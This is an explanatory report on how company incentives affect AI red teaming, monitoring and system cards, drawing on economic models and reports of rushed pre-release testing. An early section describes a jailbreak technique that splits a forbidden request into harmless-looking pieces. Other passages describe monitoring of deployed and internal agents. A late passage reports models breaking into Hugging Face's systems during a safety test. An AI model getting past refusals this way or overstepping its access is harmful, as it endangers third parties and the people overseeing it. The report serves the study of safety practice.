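# How organisational incentives shape red teaming, monitoring and model documentation at AI companies

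## What are these safety practices, and who in a company decides on them?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, normally use three practices to limit the harm a model could cause. Red teaming means having people attack the model, monitoring means watching what it does once people are using it, and model documentation means publishing an account of its uses, limits and risks. All three take staff, computing power and time that managers could spend on the next product, so how well a company does them depends partly on who controls those resources and what that person stands to gain or lose.

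### The three practices

Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, before or after release. Red teamers adapt their tests to each model, whereas an ordinary benchmark uses the same questions for every model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how testers can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. A model that refuses to explain how to steal a car may still tell a tester how to reach the ignition switch and then, in a separate conversation, which wires have to touch. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), one of the company's teams completed over 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025, on text, audio, images, video and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

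Monitoring means watching what a model does in use and acting on the findings. Companies monitor their customers mainly to find people who misuse the product. In October 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described one possible design in which a small, cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a more capable model for closer analysis. Staff can then block an account or fix the weakness that the user exploited.

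Companies also run models internally, sometimes before any customer has access, and the concern there includes what the model itself might do. An agent that writes code for its developer may have access to the developer's own systems and could do something there that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which sets out the company's rules for severe risks, lists possible safeguards, including a second AI that supervises the agent's actions and a log that nobody can edit. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a separate category for "high-risk" internal uses, such as automating AI research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that far less is known about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases.

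Model documentation is the written account of a model's uses, limits, tests and risks. A short one is a model card, and the long report that comes with a major launch is a system card. The useful part is often how sure the company is of its conclusions, which a customer or regulator would miss if they saw only the conclusions. For example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, had not crossed the company's threshold for dangerous ability in AI research. But it added in the system card that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult, and later said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

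The three practices are connected by a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the rules are conditional. Under OpenAI's framework, for instance, a model with "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well.

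These practices are now ordinary among leading developers. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies run red teaming internally, that developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a model card or system card, and that tools for monitoring and controlling models in use are widespread. They count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most of this remains voluntary, although the European Union and California have begun to require parts of it. Developers differ widely in what they test and how much they disclose.

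### Who makes the release decision

In the release decision, named people decide whether to release a model, delay it or change it. At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee makes this decision. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, but OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair and provides the resources for the safety work. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

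The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". They approve a periodic Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. However, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

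It is harder to tell who decides at Google. The company says in its *Progress Report* that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves model releases. The one-paragraph governance section of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes responsibilities as clearly defined "across all levels of the organization" but names no office or person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar gap at Meta. It gave Meta 25 percent for its public account of its governance structure, because Meta described a process ("plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide") without enough detail on which bodies carry it out.

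At OpenAI and Anthropic, then, the person who can hold back a model for safety reasons is also responsible for the company's revenue. This isn't obviously a bad arrangement, since a chief executive can enforce a delay that a committee of specialists might not be able to. But it means that one or two people weigh the commercial case against the safety case, while the specialists who know most about the risks mainly advise.

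Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the company, sometimes test its models too, usually with access that the company grants. Before launching Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. The developer largely controls the terms. OpenAI has committed to working with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing. Evaluators also have their own interests. Anthropic says that the reviewers of its Risk Reports should not be teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them.

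### A release calendar

Suppose a company finishes the main training run of a new model on 1 March. It has already promised the model to large customers for 26 April, eight weeks later.

| When | What happens | What a finding can still change | Who controls time, staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | Researchers refine the model while red teamers attack unfinished versions | The model itself, through more training | The head of research controls the computing power and hands over the versions; the head of safety controls the testers |
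| Week 2 onwards | Engineers start using the model for their own work, and internal monitoring begins | Which internal systems the model can reach | The head of research, with the security team |
| Weeks 3–5 | The safety team runs the tests in the safety framework and reports to an advisory group | Which safeguards the company must add | The head of safety controls the staff; the head of research controls the computing power |
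| Weeks 5–7 | Red teamers and a third-party evaluator attack the model with its safeguards switched on | Filters, identity checks and limits on use; the model itself only if the launch moves | The head of product sets the end date; the company grants the evaluator's access |
| Week 7 | Safety, legal and communications staff finish the system card | What outsiders learn, and sometimes the decision, if the writing exposes a gap in the tests | The head of product, who needs the card by launch day |
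| Week 8 | The release decision | Whether the model ships, waits or goes to fewer users | The chief executive |
| After 26 April | Monitoring of customers' use | Individual accounts, filters or, in a bad case, whether the model stays on sale | The head of operations, from an annual budget |

The weeks and the managers are made up, but the order of the testing follows OpenAI's published procedure. In that procedure, the results of automated tests go into a Capabilities Report, and the advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red teaming by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report follows, and the group's recommendation then goes to leadership. OpenAI says the group will try to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

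In this calendar, the timing of a problem's discovery matters most. Suppose the model gives dangerous help in biology if the user splits the request into pieces. If a red teamer finds this in week 2, the researchers train the model further, which takes some computing time, and nobody outside the company notices. In week 6 the same fix involves much more work. Retraining produces a new version, so the earlier test results no longer fully apply to the model that customers will get, and the safety team may have to run the tests again with 26 April approaching. A filter that blocks suspicious requests is quicker, so the company will probably add one, whether or not it is the better remedy. After launch, the monitoring team has to find the people who are already using the trick. If the company has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can download and run, it cannot recall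 the copies.

The head of safety in this example fully controls only the testers' working hours. Other managers provide the version to test and the computing power, and set the end date. So a well-staffed safety team can still test badly if it receives the finished model late.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval set by its own policy. It said the extra days had let its teams get better at drawing out what the model could do, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change can be read either as giving testers enough time or as relaxing a deadline the company had missed.

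### Incentives at three levels

An incentive is anything that gives an option more benefits or fewer drawbacks for whoever is choosing. In an organisation, the usual incentives are pay, promotion, budget, deadlines, reputation and legal risk, and they affect companies, teams and individuals differently.

The company's main incentives are revenue, its position against rivals, its reputation and the risk of lawsuits or fines. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. They add that many of the possible harms would fall on people outside the company, which weakens its reason to pay for prevention. Reputation and legal exposure can encourage caution, since a public failure may drive away customers and bring in regulators.

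A team's work depends on its budget and deadlines, which can put teams in conflict. The product team in the calendar needs to ship the model on 26 April, while the safety team needs to find what is wrong with it, using computing power that the research team also wants. Anthropic acknowledges this conflict. Its policy describes safety work as sometimes requiring sacrifices from several parts of the company, and says it may be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". In response, the company publishes a list of safety goals and reports whether it meets them. In effect, it puts some of its reputation at risk to keep safety work a priority.

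Employees who make safety decisions also have their own pay, promotion and standing among colleagues to consider. In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness, whose job includes setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the post offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. Equity is a share in the company's value, so the holder gains if a successful launch raises that value and loses if a scandal lowers it. Which prospect influences the holder more probably depends on how likely they think a scandal is and how soon they could sell. Employees may also fear the consequences of speaking up, and Anthropic's policies imply that this risk is real. The company promises to protect employees who report breaches of its policy from retaliation, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to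 stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

Incentives at the three levels can conflict. For example, the red teamer who finds the biology flaw in week 6 might ask for two more weeks. Waiting may well be better for the company in the long run, but the product team would miss its target, and the tester would become known as the person who delayed the launch.

The cost of a delay like this one is easy to estimate. Everyone at the company knows that the launch has moved from 26 April to 10 May, and the finance department can multiply two weeks by the expected sales. If the delay works, no customer gets the dangerous answer, but nobody can identify the person who would otherwise have been harmed. The outcome looks the same as it would if no one had ever tried the trick, in which case the delay would have achieved nothing. A manager who refuses the delay will usually see no harm either,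 and will have launched on schedule. Safety staff can report figures such as the number of flaws they found or accounts they blocked, but those figures don't show how many of the cases would have ended in harm.

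## Why would a company that wants safety spend too little on it?

A company can spend too little on safety even if everyone who works there wants its models to be safe. Economists and other researchers have described four ways this can happen. Employees may be paid for shipping a product but not for the care they take over it. The company may bear the cost of a delay while other people get most of the benefit. A shortcut may raise output this month and lower it only next year. A company that waits may lose its customers to one that doesn't. Much of this research concerns factories, sales staff or imaginary companies, so it may not apply equally well to AI developers.

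### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job includes tasks that nobody can measure. In one of their examples, a homeowner can easily check whether a building contractor finishes on time but can't measure the contractor's attention to detail. Similarly, an AI company can measure what an engineer ships but not how much care the engineer takes.

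In their model, the employer pays

S = αx + β, where x = μ(t₂) + ε

Here S is the engineer's pay, β is a fixed salary and x is measured output, such as the number of features she ships. She earns an extra α for each unit of x. Her output depends on t₂, the attention she gives to shipping, and on luck, ε. The attention she gives to care, t₁, does not appear in the formula.

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that an hour of shipping is as tiring as an hour of care, and that people like working up to a point, so they do some work without a bonus. Suppose the engineer is happy to work 40 hours a week. If α is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task, so she will spend 25 hours on shipping and 15 on care if her manager asks. Once α is above zero, every hour she moves from care to shipping earns her money and is no more tiring. She moves all 15, then works overtime until another hour is too tiring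 to be worth the bonus. Her manager sees her working longer and shipping more, but she has stopped taking care. If the product is worthless without any care, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, the employer does best to pay a flat salary.

In this version even a tiny bonus makes the worker stop spending time on care, which is unrealistically extreme. The paper also has a more general version, in which the tasks compete only partly. If an extra hour of shipping displaces half an hour of care, the employer should base the bonus on the value of an hour of shipping minus half the value of an hour of care. The bonus should be lower still if output depends heavily on luck and the worker dislikes risk. Doing one task can also make the other easier. Good automated tests let engineers ship faster, for example, so a bonus for shipping may encourage care too.

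The evidence in the paper is mostly about how employers set pay. Electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff, rather than independent agents on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. This suggests that many employers already know the danger and avoid strong bonuses. The evidence doesn't show how much care suffers when employers use strong bonuses anyway.

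AI companies don't usually publish their bonus formulas, so outsiders can't check whether engineers face this problem. It is easier to see between a company and its investors, where the company is the worker and the investors are the employer. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify them. Investors can see a new model and its sales, but they can't see most of the testing. A chief executive who paid every engineer a flat salary would therefore still have strong reasons to release new models.

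Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that employers put the easily measured tasks into one job and the others into a second, and offer strong bonuses only in the first. AI companies do something like this when they set up separate safety teams, but it works only if the two jobs really are separate. In the release calendar described earlier, the testers needed computing power that the head of research also wanted for training, so the choice between shipping and care passed from the testers to the head of research.

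### Who bears the loss

Even a company that measured care perfectly might buy too little of it. Suppose that delaying a launch by a week would cost a company $40 million, and that the extra testing would cut the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points. The incident would cost the company $500 million in lost business, repairs and compensation. It would cost society as a whole $5 billion, including the company's share. (All these figures are invented.)

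| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the incident happens | $500 million | $5 billion |
| Value of cutting its chance by 2 points | $10 million | $100 million |
| Cost of the week's delay | $40 million | $40 million |
| Net result of waiting | –$30 million | +$60 million |

The company would lose $30 million by waiting, so it launches, although society would gain $60 million from the delay. Testing would have to cut the chance of an incident by 8 percentage points for the company to break even, but by only 0.8 points for society to do so. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore skip any week of testing that cuts the chance by between 0.8 and 8 points, even though society would benefit from it.

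The table simplifies society's side of the delay. If customers just buy from a rival that week, society loses less than $40 million. If the model is worth much more to them than they pay for it, society loses more. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, take account of the benefit to customers. For a company without rivals, they show that its incentives match society's when

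L = D/(1 + C)

where D is the total harm, L is the part that the company pays, and C is the customers' own benefit for each dollar of profit. If C is 1, the company in the example should pay $2.5 billion for an incident. The week would then be worth $50 million to the company, against a cost of $40 million, and $100 million to society, against a cost of $80 million, so both would want the delay. If the company pays only a tenth of the harm, as in the table, its incentives match society's only if customers gain $9 for every $1 of profit.

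This argument holds whenever a company pays for much less of the harm than it causes, unless customers benefit enormously. But the size of the gap at a real company is hard to know because the 2 points are so difficult to estimate, and a manager who wants to launch can reasonably doubt them while accepting the $40 million. Anthropic described this problem when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

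### Why prevention earns no credit

A manager who does accept the delay has little to show for it if nothing goes wrong. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied how this affects companies over time and why they so often abandon improvement methods that work. They looked at more than a dozen cases, including semiconductor firms, chemical firms and a car company, where an engineer gave them the paper's title.

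In Repenning and Sterman's model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, or how much it achieves per hour. Capability declines without upkeep, as machines wear out and procedures go out of date, and upkeep takes time. When the team falls behind its target, managers press for more output. People give up their breaks and evenings first, and then they cut maintenance, training and documentation. This works at first, because more hours go into production and capability hasn't yet fallen. When capability does fall, the team misses its target again and managers press harder. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

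A red team could fall into the same trap. Suppose it spends 30 hours a week attacking models and 10 hours improving its tools. If it stops improving its tools before a launch, it can spend all 40 hours on attacks. But if the tools then lose a tenth of their effectiveness with each launch, 40 hours of attacks at the fourth launch will achieve slightly less than 30 hours did at the start.

Managers may never realise that they caused the decline. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers want six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. The employees find two hours by working harder and four by skipping improvement work. The managers don't see what was skipped, so they conclude that pressure produced six hours of extra effort, three times the true figure. Employees also hide their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club",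 because everyone concealed defects in the hope that someone else's would come out first. People who rescue late projects then get promoted, and they tend to favour others like themselves.

Repenning and Sterman say they saw this pattern in almost every organisation they studied. Their evidence comes from interviews, company records and a simulation built from such cases. It has no comparison group, so it can't show how common the trap is elsewhere. Some of the companies escaped the trap, usually because leaders put the time saved into further improvement.

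At least one AI company has faced the trade-off Repenning and Sterman describe. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its rounds of evaluations, it explained that the shorter one had forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. Here, though, the deadline came from a safety policy rather than a product team, and the company noticed the problem and changed the policy.

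Underinvestment in safety may be harder to notice than underinvestment in production. A factory that neglects its machines will eventually produce fewer goods, and someone will ask why. But if a red team neglects its tools, it will find fewer flaws, just as it would if the model had become safer.

### Races between developers

The argument so far has assumed that the company has no rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c – s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 – e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. If e is 0, the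 team doesn't mind who wins; if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than seeing a rival win. But the team's AI is now more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, and this costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

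s = μ/(en)

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. That happens when μ is high, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
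|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster becomes more likely with more enmity and, in these examples, with more teams. More teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win with more competitors. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information also increases the danger. When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity e, so a leader with a close rival takes very few precautions.

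The percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes one race with one prize, in which precautions always slow a team down and nobody can learn from anyone else's mistakes. Real developers release many models and usually lose customers gradually. The model still adds to the delay calculation, because its teams take too few precautions even though a disaster is equally bad for all of them, whoever causes it, and no team is passing the harm on to outsiders.

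The model in Choi and colleagues' paper is closer to a real product launch. Two companies each have a new AI product that may be unsafe. Each can release its product now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide later. A company that releases an unsafe product pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. If the product is safe and the company releases it before its rival, it keeps more than half of the market when the rival arrives.

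If the tests are perfect, releasing early teaches the companies nothing that testing wouldn't. So if an early release loses money on average, the two companies would earn the most in total if both waited. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market the first company to release keeps. Suppose each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, and that a safe product earns its company 1 while an unsafe one costs it 4.5. An early release then loses 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1 – 0.2 × 4.5). Suppose also that later profits count as much as early ones, and that the two companies' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). If the first company keeps 75 percent of the market, both will release early, whatever they expect the other to do. If it keeps 55 percent, both will wait. At 60 percent, each will do what it expects the other to do, so both may release early only because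 each fears the other will.

This kind of race is more likely when rival companies' technologies are more similar, because their products are then likely to be either both safe or both unsafe. A company with a safe product will probably face a rival whose product is also safe, so an early lead is worth more. Choi and colleagues think this matters for AI because many products are built on the same few underlying models.

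They also found that companies can wait too long. If private tests are poor and the two companies' technologies are very similar, a company can best learn whether its own product is safe by watching what happens to its rival's, so each would like the other to go first. One or both may then hold back, even though they would earn more in total if both released their products. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the companies may go from racing to waiting for each other, and then to both staying out, which is best for both when the risk is high enough.

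"Too long" means longer than would maximise the companies' combined profits. When the possible harm to society is very large, Choi and colleagues find that it is usually better for neither company to release early, so hesitation may be good for everyone else. The result also depends on people quickly discovering that a product is unsafe, and on the product being easy to withdraw. A company can't learn much from a rival's release if nobody notices the model's flaw for a year.

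### Rivalry in the companies' own rules

Companies now mention their rivals in their written safety rules. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

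OpenAI's reason is that the other company's release would already have raised the risk in the world and would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This argument is reasonable for misuse, because refusing to give instructions for a weapon prevents less harm if anyone can get them from another model. It is much weaker for accidents. If a model damages its users' computer systems by mistake, the damage is the same whether or not another company has released an unsafe model.

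Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The research group SaferAI, which scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, warned more generally in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that if several companies measure their risk against competitors, they could all weaken their standards over time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits this, but only relative to the least careful company. If that company lowers its safeguards again, OpenAI may lower its own too, while keeping them stronger than that company's.

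Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its policy's commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new policy separated what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved some of the more demanding measures into the recommendations.

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company alone might be unable to put in place some of the security measures stronger models would need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling TIME that it made no sense to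 make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will wait as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's precautions similarly depend on the size of its lead. Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a good case for safety, it will match their protections, delaying if necessary.

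In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that the revision makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have attracted much more attention than publishing a report that admits to a high risk. They also argue that other companies may weaken their own promises and use Anthropic as an excuse. They say that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could also have made cheap promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

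Even so, Williams and Freund became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They note that Anthropic didn't lower its existing protections. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, since admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

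People also disagree about how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund found such a clause in a footnote. In the 2023 policy, it covered only an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it to any competitor about to reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. But a commenter discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong said the company had clearly presented the policy as unconditional, and called the change "massive". Both accounts can be true, because most readers may think a promise is unconditional if its exception is in a footnote.

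The revision shows that Anthropic takes competition seriously, or at least wants room to respond to it. The new policy still commits Anthropic to delays when it has a clear lead, so the revision doesn't show that a company can never slow down alone.

### What pushes the other way

Customers, courts, public opinion and employees can make safety more profitable for a company. In the delay example, they would have to add $30 million to the $10 million the week is already worth.

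Customers could directly reward a company's spending on safety by paying more for a reliable model. A bank that uses AI to handle payments has good reason to do this, because it would suffer from the model's mistakes. But the bank must be able to tell a well-tested model from a poorly tested one, and it will pay only for protection that benefits it, so it has little reason to pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon.

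Liability can make a company pay for harm to strangers. When waiting reduces the risk by 2 percentage points, the company would wait if an incident cost it more than $2 billion, or 40 percent of the total harm, instead of $500 million. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the company and win in court, and the company has the money to pay them. Liability alone also doesn't stop a race. Choi and colleagues show that even if the law makes two companies' joint interests match society's, each may release too early to get ahead of the other. They suggest reducing the advantage of going first, or regulating risky releases directly.

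A good reputation can help a company hire staff and deal with regulators, and rivals may copy the practices that earn it. Anthropic says that its original policy led it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own work, but Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since published such policies. So competition can raise standards as well as lower them, at least while the safeguards are affordable and outsiders can see them.

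Employees who care about safety also affect how much a company spends on it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the engineer takes care without any bonus as long as nobody pays her more to do something else. If she also got satisfaction from careful work, which the model leaves out, a small bonus for shipping wouldn't change her behaviour but a large one might. Employees can also leave, as Daniel Kokotajlo did from OpenAI in 2024 because of safety concerns. He told Mills that AI companies have since invited him to speak to their staff. Departures can embarrass a company and make hiring harder, but they remove some of the people most likely to ask for a delay.

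These pressures work best on failures that happen often, become visible quickly and hurt paying customers. An AI coding assistant that keeps deleting its users' files will lose business within weeks, and its developer will probably fix it without legal pressure. The pressures are weaker when a model slightly raises the chance of a rare disaster, because the victims may not be customers, nobody may be able to prove which model was involved, and the damage may be more than the company could pay.

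## What does pressure to ship do to red teaming?

A company in a hurry to release a model can weaken its red teaming by giving testers less time, bringing them in later, narrowing what they look for, or overruling what they find. Outsiders hear most about short testing periods, because a tester can count the days and tell a journalist. The other three can do as much damage. For example, a red team given a month may change nothing if it starts after everyone else has finished working on the model.

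### From six months to a few days

Most of the public evidence on testing time concerns OpenAI. The company spent six months testing GPT-4, released in 2023, according to a Financial Times report summarised in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. For GPT-4o, released in May 2024, testers reportedly had one week. Futurism, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush their tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. One person told the Post that "we basically failed at the process" and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

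OpenAI denied cutting corners, though its spokesperson conceded that the launch had been stressful for employees. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for the most severe risks, said the team had enough time to complete the tests because it had done dry runs beforehand. The team member added that the schedule had "squeezed" the work, and that the team agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

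These accounts may all be true. A team that has rehearsed can get through every test on its list in a week and still have no time to follow up a surprising result. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, since any company with a launch date has to book things in advance, but it suggests few people expected the tests to delay the launch.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its new models, sometimes less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless" and thought the company should be getting more cautious. Some researchers also said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on near-final versions of its models.

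The three figures all suggest that testing has become shorter, but they come from anonymous sources and may not measure the same thing. Six months of testing for a model unlike any before it and a week for a modest successor could reflect equal care. Releases have also become more frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A company that releases an update every ten weeks can't test each one for six months unless the tests overlap. Shorter testing is therefore partly a result of the release schedule, which managers choose with competitors in mind.

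### Outside evaluators in July 2026

By July 2026, third-party evaluators were describing similar constraints at several companies. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had far less time with a model before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They also often had to share one endpoint, the connection through which outsiders send requests to a model, and the company limited how many requests they could send.

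Suppose, for example, that four evaluators share an endpoint that accepts 1,000 requests an hour, and one attempt at a long task, such as breaking into a practice computer network, takes 200 requests. With a quarter of the capacity for five days, an evaluator can make 150 attempts. If a fault occurs in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 – (1 – p)ⁿ.

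| Access | Attempts | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days, shared by four | 150 | 78% | 14% |
| Five days, sole use | 600 | over 99% | 45% |
| Four weeks, shared by four | 840 | over 99% | 57% |
| Four weeks, sole use | 3,360 | over 99% | 97% |

An evaluator with five days of shared access will probably catch the common fault and miss the rare one, which customers will run into about 1,000 times in every million attempts. The table shows that five days of sole access is almost as useful as four weeks of shared access. Better access can therefore make up for a short deadline, but the company controls both the access and the deadline.

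Cost also limits red teaming. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading AI company dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

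Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, traced the short windows, limited access and expensive tests to the fact that companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. The article has no example of a company withdrawing access from a critic, but an evaluator who fears losing access may soften a report or drop a request for another week even without a threat from the company.

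### Testing after the product is finished

The most detailed evidence on when red teams start work comes from China. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people there who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Eight worked inside technology companies as testers, engineers who also did testing or, in one case, a product manager. Two worked for outside firms that clients hire to attack their systems, two worked on government projects and five were university researchers. The interviewees' average age was 26, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. They had tested products for online shopping, social media, psychological therapy and schools, among others.

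Eleven of the interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four placed it just before public release. Ren and colleagues call red teaming this late "the last pass". A serious finding at that stage is expensive to fix, so the people who built the product have a reason to resist it. One interviewee tested an app that let shoppers try on clothes and make-up virtually. Its early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure, and colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. These testers had some leverage because Apple could refuse the app.

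Interviews like these can show that something happens and how, but not how often. Ren and colleagues recruited people through social networks and asked them to recommend others, so the interviewees may be more alike than red teamers in general. Only ten of the 17 worked at or for technology companies, and most of those tested particular products rather than the largest general-purpose models. Managers' accounts are almost entirely missing. A junior tester whose finding seems to disappear may not know that someone fixed the problem later. The study also doesn't compare rushed projects with unhurried ones, so it can't separate the effect of deadlines from that of poor management.

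Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make and the testers seem less like a threat. Some outside evaluators also want early testing, but for a different reason. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, before anyone decides whether to release it. He made this argument just after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

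Results from early testing may not hold for later versions of a model, and the same problem affects OpenAI's defence that it tests near-final models. A careful company would therefore have to test early and then test again, which takes more staff and computing power than testing once.

### A narrower search

Even with enough time, a red team can miss a problem because it is looking for something else. One interviewee worked at a social media company whose AI wrote comments under users' posts. The team of four divided up a list of forbidden keywords and checked whether the AI used them. The tester said their discussions stayed within the assigned words. Another interviewee, an expert brought in by a government project, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them. Both testers could check every term they were assigned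 without finding out whether the AI gave, for example, dangerous medical advice.

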